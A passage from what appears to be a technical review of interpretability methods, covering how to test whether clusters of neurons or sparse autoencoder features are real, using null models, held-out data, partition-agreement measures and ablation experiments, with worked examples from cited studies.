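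One null model keeps the eigenvalues of the similarity matrix (its spectrum) and replaces the eigenvectors with random ones. The legal and recipe matrix has eigenvalues of 2.9, 2.3 and 0.2 (four times). Random matrices with these eigenvalues also have two dominant patterns, but their similarities usually vary from pair to pair instead of being either 0.8 or 0.1. This null model helps distinguish separate groups from units that vary in two main ways. The new matrix won't have 1s on its diagonal, but further rotations can restore them without changing the eigenvalues.

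For neurons, randomly rotating a layer's activations has a similar effect. It keeps the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix but mixes the neurons together. Rotating the decoder directions of an SAE would not be a useful check, because it leaves the cosine similarity between every pair unchanged.

If one factor affects nearly all units, the null model can include that factor too. *Introduction to correlation networks* describes a version of modularity that compares each correlation with a matrix made from the noise bulk and the largest eigenvalue. In recordings from a mouse's biological clock, ordinary modularity failed to separate the neurons, while this version found an inner and an outer population with opposite activity. A large common factor also lowers the edge of the noise bulk, because the eigenvalues of a correlation matrix add up to the number of units. With 1,000 features and 10,000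 inputs, the edge is 1.73 without a common factor. If the largest eigenvalue is 300, the edge falls to 1.21, so a group with an eigenvalue of 1.5 is now above it.

### Untrained networks

Repeating the analysis on an untrained network shows which blocks come from the text and the network's design rather than from training. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models from the Pythia family and on randomised copies of them. In some copies they replaced every weight with a random number, keeping each weight matrix's mean and variance. In others they kept the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent input tokens. A language model then described 100 features from each SAE, and the researchers tested how well these descriptions predicted where the features fire.

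In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped. Scores were near chance only in a control that gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared. But the features differed in complexity. Those in the randomised models mostly responded to one or a few tokens, while those in the trained model became less tied to particular tokens in later layers.

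Features that each detect a single word can produce blocks. "Plaintiff" and "defendant" often occur in the same documents, so an untrained network with one feature for each word could have a block of legal features in a matrix of how often features fire in the same document. The features would also have convincing labels. The block would correctly describe the texts, but it would not be evidence that the network had learned to group legal ideas.

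The choice of randomised network depends on the claim being tested. Keeping the trained embeddings and randomising the later layers tests whether a block requires training in those layers. Testing partly trained versions of the network can show when the block appears. These comparisons work poorly for groups of neurons that influence the same predictions, because an untrained network's predictions are meaningless.

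### Why groups need new data

Clustering makes groups different from each other, so testing the difference on the same data gives false significance. Suppose 100 features each have one value, drawn from a single normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Splitting them into a high half and a low half gives averages of about 0.8 and −0.8. An ordinary t-test on these halves gives a p-value below $10^{-20}$, although there is only one group.

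*Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering* (Gao, Bien and Witten, 2020) showed the same effect by dividing 100 random points in a plane into three clusters. Across 2,000 repetitions, a standard test of the difference between two clusters produced far too many low p-values.

Setting aside half of the features doesn't help. If we cluster 50 features and assign each of the other 50 to the closest cluster, high values will join the high cluster and low values the low one, so the new groups will again differ by about 1.6. Gao and colleagues found that this kind of splitting still badly inflated significance.

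A researcher can test a block by splitting the documents in half, choosing the groups using the first half, and recomputing the similarities on the second half with the groups unchanged. Correlations that were high only by chance will then fall to about zero. Each document should go entirely into one half, because neighbouring tokens are not independent. All choices, including the resolution, must use only the first half.

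The features in a block that passes this test do fire together on text of this kind, but the block may still be part of a gradient. For example, if we cut the six temperature features into two groups of three, the average similarity is 0.73 within groups and 0.40 between them, and any amount of new data would confirm the difference. To test the boundary, we have to check whether similarity drops between the units on either side of it. It does for the legal and recipe features, but not for the temperature features. This check also needs new data, because the method may have placed the boundary at an accidental dip in similarity.

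### Selective inference

Selective inference corrects the p-value instead of setting data aside. Gao and colleagues ask how far apart two clusters would be by chance, considering only data that would have led to the same clusters. Their method has three steps:

1. It moves the two clusters closer together or farther apart along the line between their centres, leaving everything else unchanged.
2. It finds the set $S$ of distances at which the clustering algorithm would still return the same two clusters.
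3. It calculates the p-value using only those distances.

If $d$ is the observed distance and $D$ is the distance that would occur by chance, then

$$p=P(D\ge d \mid D\in S)$$

In one example, the algorithm returned the same clusters whenever the centres were at least 2.8 apart. Suppose this holds for two clusters of ten units each, with two measurements per unit and a standard deviation of 1. If the centres are 3.0 apart, an ordinary test gives a p-value of about $2\times10^{-10}$. The corrected p-value is 0.055, because the corrected test compares 3.0 only with distances of at least 2.8, and 3.0 is not unusual among those. If the centres are 4.0 apart, the corrected p-value is about $10^{-9}$, so the method can still detect clear groups.

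Gao and colleagues developed selective inference for hierarchical clustering. *Selective inference for k-means clustering* (2022) extends it to k-means, and *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering* (2023) tests one measurement at a time, which shows which measurements differ between two clusters. *Post-clustering difference testing* (2022) introduces three more methods and describes earlier work that combined selective inference with data splitting.

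Selective inference has limited use for neural networks. Gao and colleagues assume independent, normally distributed errors with equal variance, but SAE activations are mostly zeros. Their calculation also doesn't cover Leiden or spectral clustering of joint firings. Selective inference is most valuable when data are scarce, as with patients or single cells. A language model can process as many new documents as a researcher wants, so splitting the inputs is simpler and usually more reliable.

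### Measuring agreement between partitions

If a partition reflects clear groups, it should change little when a researcher uses other documents, a different algorithm or a slightly different resolution. Two common measures of agreement between partitions correct for the agreement expected by chance.

The adjusted Rand index (ARI) counts pairs of units. Let $n_{ij}$ be the number of units in both group $i$ of one partition and group $j$ of the other. Let $a_i$ and $b_j$ be the sizes of those groups, and $n$ the total number of units. Then

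$$\text{ARI}=\frac{P-E}{\frac12(A+B)-E},\qquad E=\frac{AB}{\binom n2}$$

where $P=\sum_{ij}\binom{n_{ij}}{2}$ is the number of pairs that are together in both partitions, $A=\sum_i\binom{a_i}{2}$ and $B=\sum_j\binom{b_j}{2}$ are the numbers together in each one, and $E$ is the value of $P$ expected by chance.

Adjusted mutual information (AMI) measures how much knowing a unit's group in one partition reveals about its group in the other. For partitions $U$ and $V$,

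$$\text{AMI}=\frac{I-E[I]}{\frac12\left(H(U)+H(V)\right)-E[I]},\qquad I=\sum_{ij}\frac{n_{ij}}{n}\log\frac{n\,n_{ij}}{a_i\,b_j}$$

Here $I$ is the mutual information and $E[I]$ is its average for random partitions with the same group sizes. The entropy of $U$, $H(U)=-\sum_i\frac{a_i}{n}\log\frac{a_i}{n}$, measures how uncertain a random unit's group is, and $H(V)$ is defined the same way for $V$. Like the ARI, the AMI is 1 for identical partitions and about 0 for chance agreement.

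Suppose one run separates the legal and recipe features correctly, while another puts L3 with the recipe features. Four pairs of features are together in both partitions, compared with 2.8 expected by chance. The ARI is (4 − 2.8)/(6.5 − 2.8) = 0.32, and the AMI is 0.36. Moving one feature has such a large effect because the example has only six.

The ARI mainly reflects large groups because it is computed from pairs of units, and a group of 1,000 units contains 499,500 pairs while a group of ten contains 45. A small block could disappear without changing the ARI noticeably. For a single block, a better measure is the Jaccard similarity between its members and those of the closest group in the other partition.

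*Community detection in networks* (2016) describes another test of stability, which slightly alters the graph, finds the groups again and compares them with the original ones. However, a method can be consistently wrong. For example, at suitable resolutions, the Constant Potts Model always divides the temperature features into the same two groups of three. Stability is evidence that the data and the method determine the partition, but a null model is still needed to show that the groups are more stable than those found in a band or in random data.

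### SAEs with different random seeds

Comparing SAEs is harder because their features differ. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights. They matched the features one to one to maximize total cosine similarity, once using encoder vectors and once using decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7.

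By this definition, two SAEs with about 131,000 features each shared only 30% of their features in Llama 3 8B, and two with about 33,000 each shared 42% in Pythia-160M. Among nine SAEs for the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the others. Some of the unmatched features still had accurate descriptions, so an understandable feature may not be reproducible.

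Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared in the others. A match required only a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Longer training reduced the unstable share only to about 8%.

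Stability also depended on the type of SAE. TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the strongest features, had 9.8% unstable features and explained 89% of the variance in the activations. An older type that penalises total activity had only 0.3% unstable features at a similar sparsity, but it explained 83% of the variance. In an untrained GPT-2, the share of stable features fell sharply, although their descriptions could still score well, so checking reproducibility across seeds can reveal a problem that is not visible from the description scores.

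Together, the unstable features covered nearly the same part of the activation space in every SAE, so they were not random directions. But each SAE divided that part up differently, and a block of features with similar decoder directions could therefore reappear under another seed with entirely new members. If only 30% of features have partners, a block of ten will have three that do, on average, and an ARI based on those three would be a poor measure of whether the block survived.

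One solution is to compare what the blocks do instead of which features they contain. For each document, one can calculate the share of a block's features that fire, then look for a block in the other SAE whose share rises and falls on the same documents. One can also compare the sets of directions that the two blocks cover. A match on either measure would support the claim that the block reflects structure in the network or its data, and not only in one SAE.

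### Recovering planted groups

To measure what a pipeline can find, researchers can add groups to randomised data. For example, they might take features that each fire in 100 of 10,000 windows, rotate their records to remove real associations, and then move 30 firings of each of ten features to the same 30 windows. Any two of the ten now have a phi of about 0.30, and each still fires in 100 windows. Repeating this with smaller groups and fewer shared windows shows where the pipeline begins to fail.

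This test is essential for interpreting negative results. If a pipeline usually misses planted groups of ten features, finding no small blocks in the real matrix is weak evidence that there are none. Planting a gradient is equally useful because it shows how often the pipeline reports boundaries where none exist.

Planted structure can also help explain a result. Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial activations from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 80 pointing in general directions and 20 lying in a single plane. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but the features they learned in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. Crowding many features into a few dimensions is therefore enough to produce the instability seen in GPT-2, though the experiment doesn't prove that every unstable feature in GPT-2 has this cause.

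### The lobes study

Li and colleagues carried out one of the best-known tests of large groups of features in an SAE. They ran the language model Gemma-2-2b on 50,000 documents from the Pile, a large mixed corpus. Using an SAE for layer 12 with about 16,000 features, they recorded which features fired in the same 256-token window. They then divided the features into groups by spectral clustering and called the groups lobes, by analogy with the brain.

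With two groups, one lobe was most active on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three groups, the English lobe split in two, with one part for short messages and dialogue and the other mainly for scientific papers.

The researchers tested in two ways whether features that fire together also have similar decoder directions. They first clustered the features again using decoder cosines and calculated the adjusted mutual information (AMI) between the two partitions. The AMI was 954 standard deviations above the average for randomly shuffled cosine labels. They then trained a simple classifier on 80% of the features to predict a feature's lobe from its decoder direction, and tested it on the remaining 20%. Its accuracy was 74 standard deviations above that of classifiers given random directions. Of the five measures of joint firing, phi agreed best with the decoder directions.

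These results are strong evidence that joint firing and geometry are related. They don't measure how closely, because with so many features even weak agreement is highly significant. For example, if each measure divided 16,000 features into two equal groups, an AMI of only about 0.06 would be 954 standard deviations above chance. The two partitions would then agree on about 64% of the features, compared with 50% for random ones.

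The tests also don't show that there are two or three separate lobes. If the features formed a smooth gradient from code to conversation, and both joint firing and decoder directions followed it, clustering by either measure would cut the gradient near the middle. The partitions would then agree, the classifier would predict them well, and the tests would reject both null models by a huge margin, even though no boundary existed. Spectral clustering can't show whether the lobes are separate, since it returns as many groups as the user requests.

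Li and colleagues conclude that the lobes are real and not a statistical fluke. This is justified if "real" means that the division reflects an association between joint firing and geometry. To show that the lobes are separate rather than two ends of a gradient, one could take each feature's average phi with its own lobe and subtract its average phi with the other. Few features would have a difference near zero if the lobes were distinct, but many would if they formed a gradient. Comparing the eigenvalue gap with the gap from a planted gradient would also help.

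Testing other explanations requires different null models. Shuffling labels only among features of similar frequency would test whether frequency explains the link between joint firing and geometry. Clustering features separately on code and on English would show how much the lobes depend on the mixture of texts. Li and colleagues used another run of 10,000 documents to check which lobe was most active on each type of document. This helps to interpret the lobes, but features grouped by joint firing in a mixed corpus would be expected to follow document types anyway. They don't report whether the lobes reappear in separate halves of the documents, in another SAE or in an untrained network.

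### Agreement with a second measurement

Agreement between two methods is more informative when they measure different things. *Towards Spectroscopy* found 510 susceptibility clusters, which group tokens in context by how 32 components of Pythia-14M, such as attention heads, respond when a token becomes slightly more common in the data. The clustering did not use an SAE, but 259 of the clusters matched an SAE feature.

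To match a cluster to an SAE feature, the researchers took up to 30 examples from the cluster and ranked the features by their average activation on them. A feature counted as active on an example if its activation there was at least 0.1 and among the highest 10% in a window of about 60 tokens. They selected the highest-ranked feature that was active on at least 80% of the examples. On examples from other clusters, almost all the matched features were active less than 5% of the time, so features that are always on don't explain the result.

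Many clusters consist of a single token in a particular role, such as an opening bracket after the name of a function. A feature for opening brackets in general could match such a cluster without distinguishing that role. A useful null model would group examples by token alone and count how many of those groups have a matching feature. If about half of them did, the 50.8% would mainly show that both methods can recognise tokens.

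Two other controls support the clusters themselves. In five larger Pythia models, with up to 1.4 billion parameters, members of the same cluster still had similar responses, while random sets of tokens did not. When simple random noise replaced the original method of sampling the model's weights, which takes account of the model's errors, the analysis found only 288 clusters and no longer separated opening from closing quotation marks.

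The unmatched clusters may still be valid, because the SAE features came from a different model and the clustering put each token in only one group, even if several features described it. *Towards Spectroscopy* warns against overinterpreting the match rate. The matches suggest that some patterns don't depend on one method, but they don't show that either method has found separate parts of the network.

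### A checklist for blocks

The order below puts inexpensive checks that can change the matrix before more demanding ones:

1. Write down the similarity measure, the algorithm and the score for a block before looking at the results, and record every setting tried. This makes it possible to repeat the same search on random data.
2. Recompute the matrix without dominant inputs and extreme activations. If the block remains, a handful of inputs did not create it.
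3. Plant groups and gradients in randomised data. The results show which groups the pipeline can detect and how often it invents boundaries.
4. Run the whole pipeline on null models that keep feature frequencies, busy passages and the mix of texts. If the method fits a chosen pattern, compare it with random masks too. A block that passes is stronger than these properties would produce.
5. Recompute the similarities on new documents without changing the groups. This supports the claim that the units are related on text of the same kind.
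6. Compare similarities just across the boundary with those between neighbours inside the block, again on new documents. A sharp drop supports a separate group over a gradient.
7. Repeat the analysis with other algorithms, resolutions and random seeds, and report the ARI or AMI. For SAEs, compare the blocks' activity as well as their matched features. Agreement shows that the block doesn't depend on one arbitrary choice.
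8. Repeat it on an untrained network. If the block is absent there, training probably produced it.
9. Look for the block with a different kind of measurement, and compare the agreement with a null model that keeps simple shared causes such as token identity. This supports the claim that the block is more than a product of one measure.
10. Switch off the block's units and measure the effect on the network's output, because none of the earlier checks can show that the network uses them together.

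## Testing blocks by intervening on the network

A network may not use all the units in a block together, even if their activity varies together. Suppose the three legal features all fire on contracts, but later layers respond only to L1. The features would still form a block, even on new documents, but switching off L2 and L3 would not affect the output. To test whether a group matters to a network, researchers change the activity of the group's units and measure the effect on the output.

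### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

The most common intervention is ablation, which switches off chosen units, usually by setting their activations to zero. Researchers use it to test three claims:

| Claim | What to switch off | Result that supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity: the behaviour depends on the group | The group | The behaviour breaks down |
| Sufficiency: the group can do the job of its layers alone | All other units in the same layers | The behaviour survives |
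| Specificity: the group serves this behaviour in particular | The group | Other behaviours survive |

A group can pass one of these tests and fail the others. For example, a neuron that keeps activations at a normal size might be necessary for every behaviour and specific to none. A group can easily pass the sufficiency test if it includes nearly all the units. Passing also means nothing if the layers being tested don't matter for the behaviour, because every group then passes.

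Removing any group of units often does some harm, so a fair test also removes random groups with the same number of units in each layer. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) used such controls on the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small. In the main task, the model reads four words and then the first three again, and should predict the fourth. Huang chose the five heads whose removal did the most harm on 100 examples, then tested them on 100 others. Removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the correct word by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for other heads from the same layers.

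It is less clear that the five heads are specific to copying. Huang removed them one at a time and subtracted the harm to an arithmetic task from the harm to copying. The difference was 0.139, compared with 0.011 for random heads (p = 0.078), but it fell to 0.056 in a larger repeat (p = 0.274). Because the heads were removed individually, the results give little evidence about them as a group.

The choice of metric and the point where the code intervenes can both change such results. GPT-2 small answered none of the arithmetic problems correctly, so its accuracy could not fall, and only the log-probability could show harm. An attention layer mixes its heads before it produces its output, so zeroing part of that output removes a mixture of all the heads. When Huang made this mistake on purpose, the measured effects had a correlation of only 0.057 with the correct ones.

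Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested specificity on six tasks in five language models. For each task they found a circuit, a set of units important for that task. With circuits made of attention heads and whole MLPs, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. With circuits made of individual neurons, the gap was 29.4 points. Removing either kind of circuit usually did more harm than removing random sets of the same size and type. A comparison with random sets can therefore show that units are important for a task, but they may be equally important for other tasks.

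The neuron circuits varied more from one input to the next than the circuits of heads and MLPs did. Neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up a median of 3.9% of the circuit for a single example, compared with 88.6% for heads and MLPs. A group of neurons found by averaging over many inputs may therefore be a small part of what the network uses on any one input.

### Clustering networks by their weights

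Early work on groups of neurons used only a network's weights. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) treated image-recognition networks as graphs in which the link between two neurons is the absolute value of the weight connecting them. They divided each network into 12 groups by spectral clustering and calculated the Ncut. They then repeated this on 50 copies of the network with the weights shuffled within each layer, a null model that preserves the strengths of the weights but not their arrangement.

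Many trained networks had a lower Ncut than all of their shuffled copies, and large networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, had a lower Ncut than at least 99 of 100. Some of the smaller networks had been pruned, meaning that most of their weights were deleted during training. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of the work, reports a test of whether the pattern of remaining links was enough to explain the result. The test shuffled only the remaining weights, leaving the pattern of links unchanged, and the networks still had a lower Ncut than the shuffled copies.

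The groups were statistically clear but far from separate. For pruned networks that learned to read handwritten digits with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, the Ncut for ten groups was 6.69. The shuffled copies averaged 7.42, with a standard deviation of about 0.03, so the real networks' Ncut was more than 20 standard deviations lower. Dividing the Ncut by the number of groups gives the average share of a group's link weight that crosses its boundary. This share was 67% in the real networks and 74% after shuffling. With only two groups, the real networks were not significantly different from their shuffled copies.

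Filan and colleagues also trained networks on pairs of images placed side by side. In one version, the network had to give the last digit of the sum of the two images' class numbers, so it could usefully process each half separately. In the other version, both images always had the same class. Compared with their shuffled copies, the networks in the first version were more clearly divided into groups. This suggests that the groups can reflect a division of labour, but it doesn't show what any group does.

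Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, went on to switch the groups off. They clustered neurons by weights or by correlated activity, split each cluster by layer, and compared every piece with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. An unusually large number of the pieces did more harm than the random groups. The typical piece often did not. To compare them, the researchers averaged the score

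$$\frac{2x}{x+\mu}$$

where $x$ is the loss of accuracy from removing a piece and $\mu$ is the average loss from removing the random groups. A score of 1 means equal harm. Using weights to cluster a whole network gave an average of 1.21 for VGG-16, a network trained on ImageNet, and 0.68 for a similar network trained on CIFAR-10. For a single piece, these scores would mean about 1.5 times and half the harm of a random group.

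The pieces also showed little specificity. In every network tested this way, removing a piece affected the classes of image more evenly, on average, than removing random neurons did. But a single artificial image could often activate a whole piece unusually strongly, so the neurons in a piece may respond to related visual patterns that several classes share. Hod and colleagues recommend their method for finding groups that deserve closer study.

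### Modules of SAE features

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, looked for groups that correspond to concepts, such as China, and relations, such as "capital city of". They ran the language model Gemma 2 2B on short prompts with an SAE at every layer, and built a graph for each prompt in three steps:

1. They kept the five strongest features at each token in each layer.
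2. They linked two features in adjacent layers if their activations across the prompt's tokens had a correlation above 0.9.
3. They removed features that fire on more than 1% of tokens in a large corpus, then took the connected pieces of the graph as candidate modules.

These correlations are weak evidence by themselves. A prompt has only a few dozen tokens, so two features can have a correlation of 1 just because both fired on the same single token. The case for the modules therefore depends on the interventions.

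When asked for the capital of China, the model originally gave "Beijing" a probability of 97%. After the researchers switched off the China module, the most likely answers were Madrid (39%), Warsaw and Rome, so the model still named capitals, but of the wrong countries. When they switched off the module for capital cities instead, the most likely next word was "the", followed by "China".

The researchers also amplified modules, which means raising their features' activations. For example, they switched off the China module and amplified the one for Nigeria, and counted a success if the model answered as though the question had been about Nigeria. The table shows how often the answer changed as intended:

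| Task | Concept changed | Relation changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translating words | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Changing verbs, for example to the past tense | 48% | 23% | 19% |

Amplification shows that a module can cause an answer. It is a weaker test than a sufficiency test because the other features in the same layers stay active and may contribute much of the effect.

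For country facts, Deng and colleagues repeated the experiment with only the most influential feature of each module. The success rates were 83% for concepts, 83% for relations and 75% for both, so one feature per module produced most of the effect, though the other features add something. A comparison with random features from the same layers would help show whether it matters exactly which features are in a module.

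Removing country modules had more specific effects than removing verb modules. Accuracy without country modules was 100% on questions about other countries and relations, 93% on translation and 100% on verbs. Removing verb modules reduced accuracy to 73% on countries, 64% on translation and 63% on other verb questions.

The study covered only ten countries, eleven words and eight verbs, and the researchers chose by hand which pieces of the graph represented each concept or relation. For countries, they chose pieces whose removal changed the answer in a sensible way, so the ablation results partly reflect that choice. The amplification results are better evidence because those tests used a different style of prompt from the one used to produce the modules.

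### Neuron communities

Deng and colleagues started from tasks they had chosen. Shilov and colleagues instead looked for groups of neurons that influence the same predictions on ordinary text, then investigated what these groups, which they call neuron communities, do.

The researchers collected ten million prompts for Llama-3.1-8B, half from educational web pages, a quarter from Wikipedia and a quarter from mathematical text, and added about half a million prompts on topics such as code and grammar. For each prompt, they recorded the five most influential neurons in each layer. To check their measure of influence, they compared its results with those of an earlier study that identified arithmetic neurons in layer 18. Across four kinds of arithmetic question, the 40 neurons with the highest average influence included 61% to 93% of the known ones.

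They then linked neurons by the z-scores of how often they appeared together, divided this graph with the Leiden algorithm at six resolutions, and kept communities of up to 128 neurons. They left out the last two layers, where the influence on each prediction seemed to be spread over more neurons.

They then tested the communities on another ten million prompts. To measure how much an ablation changed a prediction, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence

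$$D=\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

where $p(y)$ is the original probability of next token $y$ and $q(y)$ is its probability after the ablation. If the model was originally certain of a token, a divergence of 0.7 means that the token's probability fell to about 50%, and 0.2 means that it fell to about 82%. For a chosen set of layers, a community had to pass three tests:

- Community necessity: switching off the community's neurons in those layers gives a divergence of at least 0.7.
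- Layer necessity: switching off all MLP neurons in those layers, except the "always on" ones, gives a divergence of at least 0.7.
- Sufficiency: switching off all MLP neurons in those layers, except the community and the "always on" ones, gives a divergence of at most 0.2.

Layer necessity matters because almost any group would be sufficient in layers that don't affect the prediction. Attention heads and all other layers stay on throughout, so a sufficient community replaces only the other MLP neurons in its own layers.

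On 10.3% of the new prompts, at least one community passed all three tests for at least one layer. A single community explained four or more layers on 8.7% of prompts, and 12 or more on 3.3%. Communities of at most 16 neurons explained at least one layer on 6.7% of prompts.

The search tested thousands of communities and, for each one, every unbroken run in the list of layers that contain its neurons, so it had many chances to succeed. A community with neurons in six layers has 21 such runs. Shilov and colleagues therefore compared the real communities with shuffled ones in a smaller experiment that used one million prompts for discovery. They swapped neurons between communities within each layer, which preserved each community's size and layers and how often each neuron appeared. The real communities explained 9.94% of prompts and the shuffled ones 2.91%. The correct grouping therefore accounts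 for most of the coverage, while the rest may come from neurons influential enough to pass with almost any others they are grouped with.

The same run also tested communities built from the most active neurons, without measuring their influence on the prediction. These explained only 2.5% to 2.7% of prompts, slightly fewer than the shuffled communities, whose neurons the researchers had originally chosen for their influence. Strong joint activity was therefore a much poorer guide than joint influence for finding communities that explain prompts.

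A language model sorted 5,281 of the communities by function. About 42% complete common phrases such as "each other", and about 20% mainly suppress a particular word. Only 2.9% deal with grammar, but they cover 15.3% of the explained prompts because grammatical choices are frequent. Examples include a community of nine neurons that selects "is" or "are" after "there", one of eight that helps with addition, and one of seven that copies a name from earlier in the text.

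### The six "an" neurons

The community that promotes words beginning with a vowel after "an" has one neuron in each of layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14. The researchers tested it on 8,000 prompts ending in "an", chosen at random regardless of whether the community had passed the three tests on them. The last column shows the average change in the probability of the model's original first choice. Before any ablation, that probability averaged 0.57.

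| Switched off in the six layers | Median divergence | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|
| The six neurons | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| All neurons except the four "always on" ones | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| All neurons except the six and the four "always on" ones | 0.053 | 0.08 |

Removing six random neurons left most predictions nearly unchanged. Removing the community also had little effect on a few prompts, such as those ending in "to give you an", where "example" is likely anyway because the phrase is common.

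Removing only the six neurons gave a higher median divergence than removing them together with almost all the others in their layers. This may be because some of the other neurons push the prediction towards different words, and the six normally outweigh them.

To see how the six share the work, Shilov and colleagues took 100 prompts on which the community had passed the tests. They tried all 64 combinations of the six neurons, with every other neuron in those layers off except the "always on" ones:

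| Members left on | Mean divergence |
|---|---|
| None | 4.56 |
| Layer 14 | 0.68 |
| Layers 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| Layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Layers 2, 8 and 13 | 2.20 |
| Layers 2, 8, 12 and 13 | 0.65 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| All six | 0.06 |

The neuron in layer 14 has the strongest effect alone, but the community can work without it. The researchers call this redundant voting: several neurons contribute to the same result and can partly replace one another. This explains why the group is necessary although no single member is. The table also shows that two neurons can do almost as well as six, so a community that passes the three tests may still be larger than it needs to be.

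In the community that copies names, by contrast, removing a single neuron in layer 23 raised the mean divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. A community can therefore pass the tests because its members all contribute to the effect or because one of them accounts for most of it. Testing combinations of neurons can distinguish these cases, but the 42 neurons in a community for multiplication have about 4.4 trillion combinations, so for larger groups only a sample could be tested.

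### What the community tests leave out

Shilov and colleagues note that they measured influence and switched off neurons only at the last position of a prompt, so in the prompt "2+5=" they would miss neurons that read the two numbers at earlier positions. They also note that Leiden puts each neuron in only one community at each resolution, although a neuron may have several roles.

The results also depend on the text and the resolutions. A community may go undiscovered because its behaviour is rare in the corpus, the influence score misses its neurons, or the partition separates them, so the 10.3% is not an upper limit on how much of the model small groups can explain. The descriptions of the communities are less certain than the test results because a language model wrote them, and its labels may be wrong or too broad.

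Another limit is that the researchers tested a community only on prompts where at least one member was among the five most influential neurons in its layer. This can make an individual community look more specific than it is. It doesn't inflate the 10.3%, because untested prompts count as unexplained and the same rule applied to the shuffled communities.

For example, the full "an" community passed all three tests on 20,339 prompts, 99.7% of which end in "an". But this count excludes prompts where removing the community does harm if the community isn't sufficient there or if no member was influential enough for a test. A direct test of specificity would remove the community on random prompts that don't end in "an" and measure the divergence. The sample of 8,000 prompts shows that the community matters for most uses of "an", but it doesn't test specificity.

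### Unusual internal states

Setting a unit to zero can put the network in a state that it never normally reaches. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains that zero ablation removes both a unit's average activation and the variation around that average, while mean ablation replaces the activation with its average and so removes only the variation. Suppose a neuron's activation averages 5 and always lies between 4.9 and 5.1. It carries very little information about the input, but setting it to zero changes it by about 5 and could do a lot of damage. Mean ablation would change it by at most 0.1.

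Li and Subramani repeated their experiments with mean ablation and reached the same conclusions, so the choice of ablation method doesn't always matter. It should matter less for an SAE feature, which is normally zero on most inputs. A sufficiency test is a more extreme case because it can switch off tens of thousands of neurons at once.

Even when every unit has a normal value, the combination may be abnormal. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* with two units whose joint activity stays within a circle. If the circle is centred on zero and has a radius of 1, the states (1, 0) and (0, 1) can both occur. Taking the first value from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and never occurs naturally. Such a change is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers,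 but it can activate a pathway that the network doesn't normally use.

An intervention can produce the expected answer for the wrong reason. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu (2026) planted hidden pathways in language models. These pathways stayed inactive on all normal test prompts. Liu then used a method that trains an intervention to produce a particular answer. On a task about gender, between 81% and 100% of the method's successes worked mainly through planted pathways. Plain ablation is probably less vulnerable because it doesn't train anything, but trying many groups and keeping the ones that work may carry a similar risk, since it is also a search.

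One can test for general disruption by making a change of the same size that is unrelated to what the units compute. Kousar and Zia did this with image-recognition networks in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026). The "blocks" in their title are components that combine information from different parts of an image. For each component, they replaced the output with its average and measured the loss of accuracy. They then made a change of the same size in the same place, but shuffled it across the output's channels.

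In the smallest MambaVision model, ablating a component by replacing its output reduced accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average. The shuffled ablation reduced it by almost the same amount; the average difference was between −0.044 and 0.016 points. In DeiT-Small, which uses only attention, the real ablation reduced accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the shuffled one, so the method can detect when a component's content matters.

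This control would also be useful for groups of neurons. Random neurons often have activations near zero on a given prompt, so switching off six of them may barely change the network's state. The six "an" neurons probably have much larger activations. Comparing the effect of switching them off with the effect of an equally large change in the same layers would show more clearly that the neurons' content matters, and not only the size of the change.

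### Redundancy and self-repair

A group can also seem unnecessary because other units compensate when it is removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-studied case in GPT-2 small. After "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", three attention heads help the model choose "Mary", which scores 2.57 higher than "John". Removing all three heads lowers this difference by only 0.28, because eight backup heads take over. Removing the three heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

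Kousar and Zia found larger effects of this kind in MambaVision. Removing all components of one type together did 3.7 to 8.4 times as much damage as the total from removing each one alone. This excess was much smaller for shuffled changes of the same size, so general disruption doesn't explain most of it.

Backups of this kind can be missing from a block altogether. A unit that has no effect until another group fails will look irrelevant in any matrix of influence computed on the intact network. To find such units, Gong and colleagues measure how much the effect of removing a unit $u$ grows once a group $S$ is gone:

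$$\text{score}(u)=E(u\text{ removed after }S)-E(u\text{ removed alone})$$

where $E$ measures the size of the change in the model's predictions. A unit that is equally important in both cases scores zero, while a backup has a high score.

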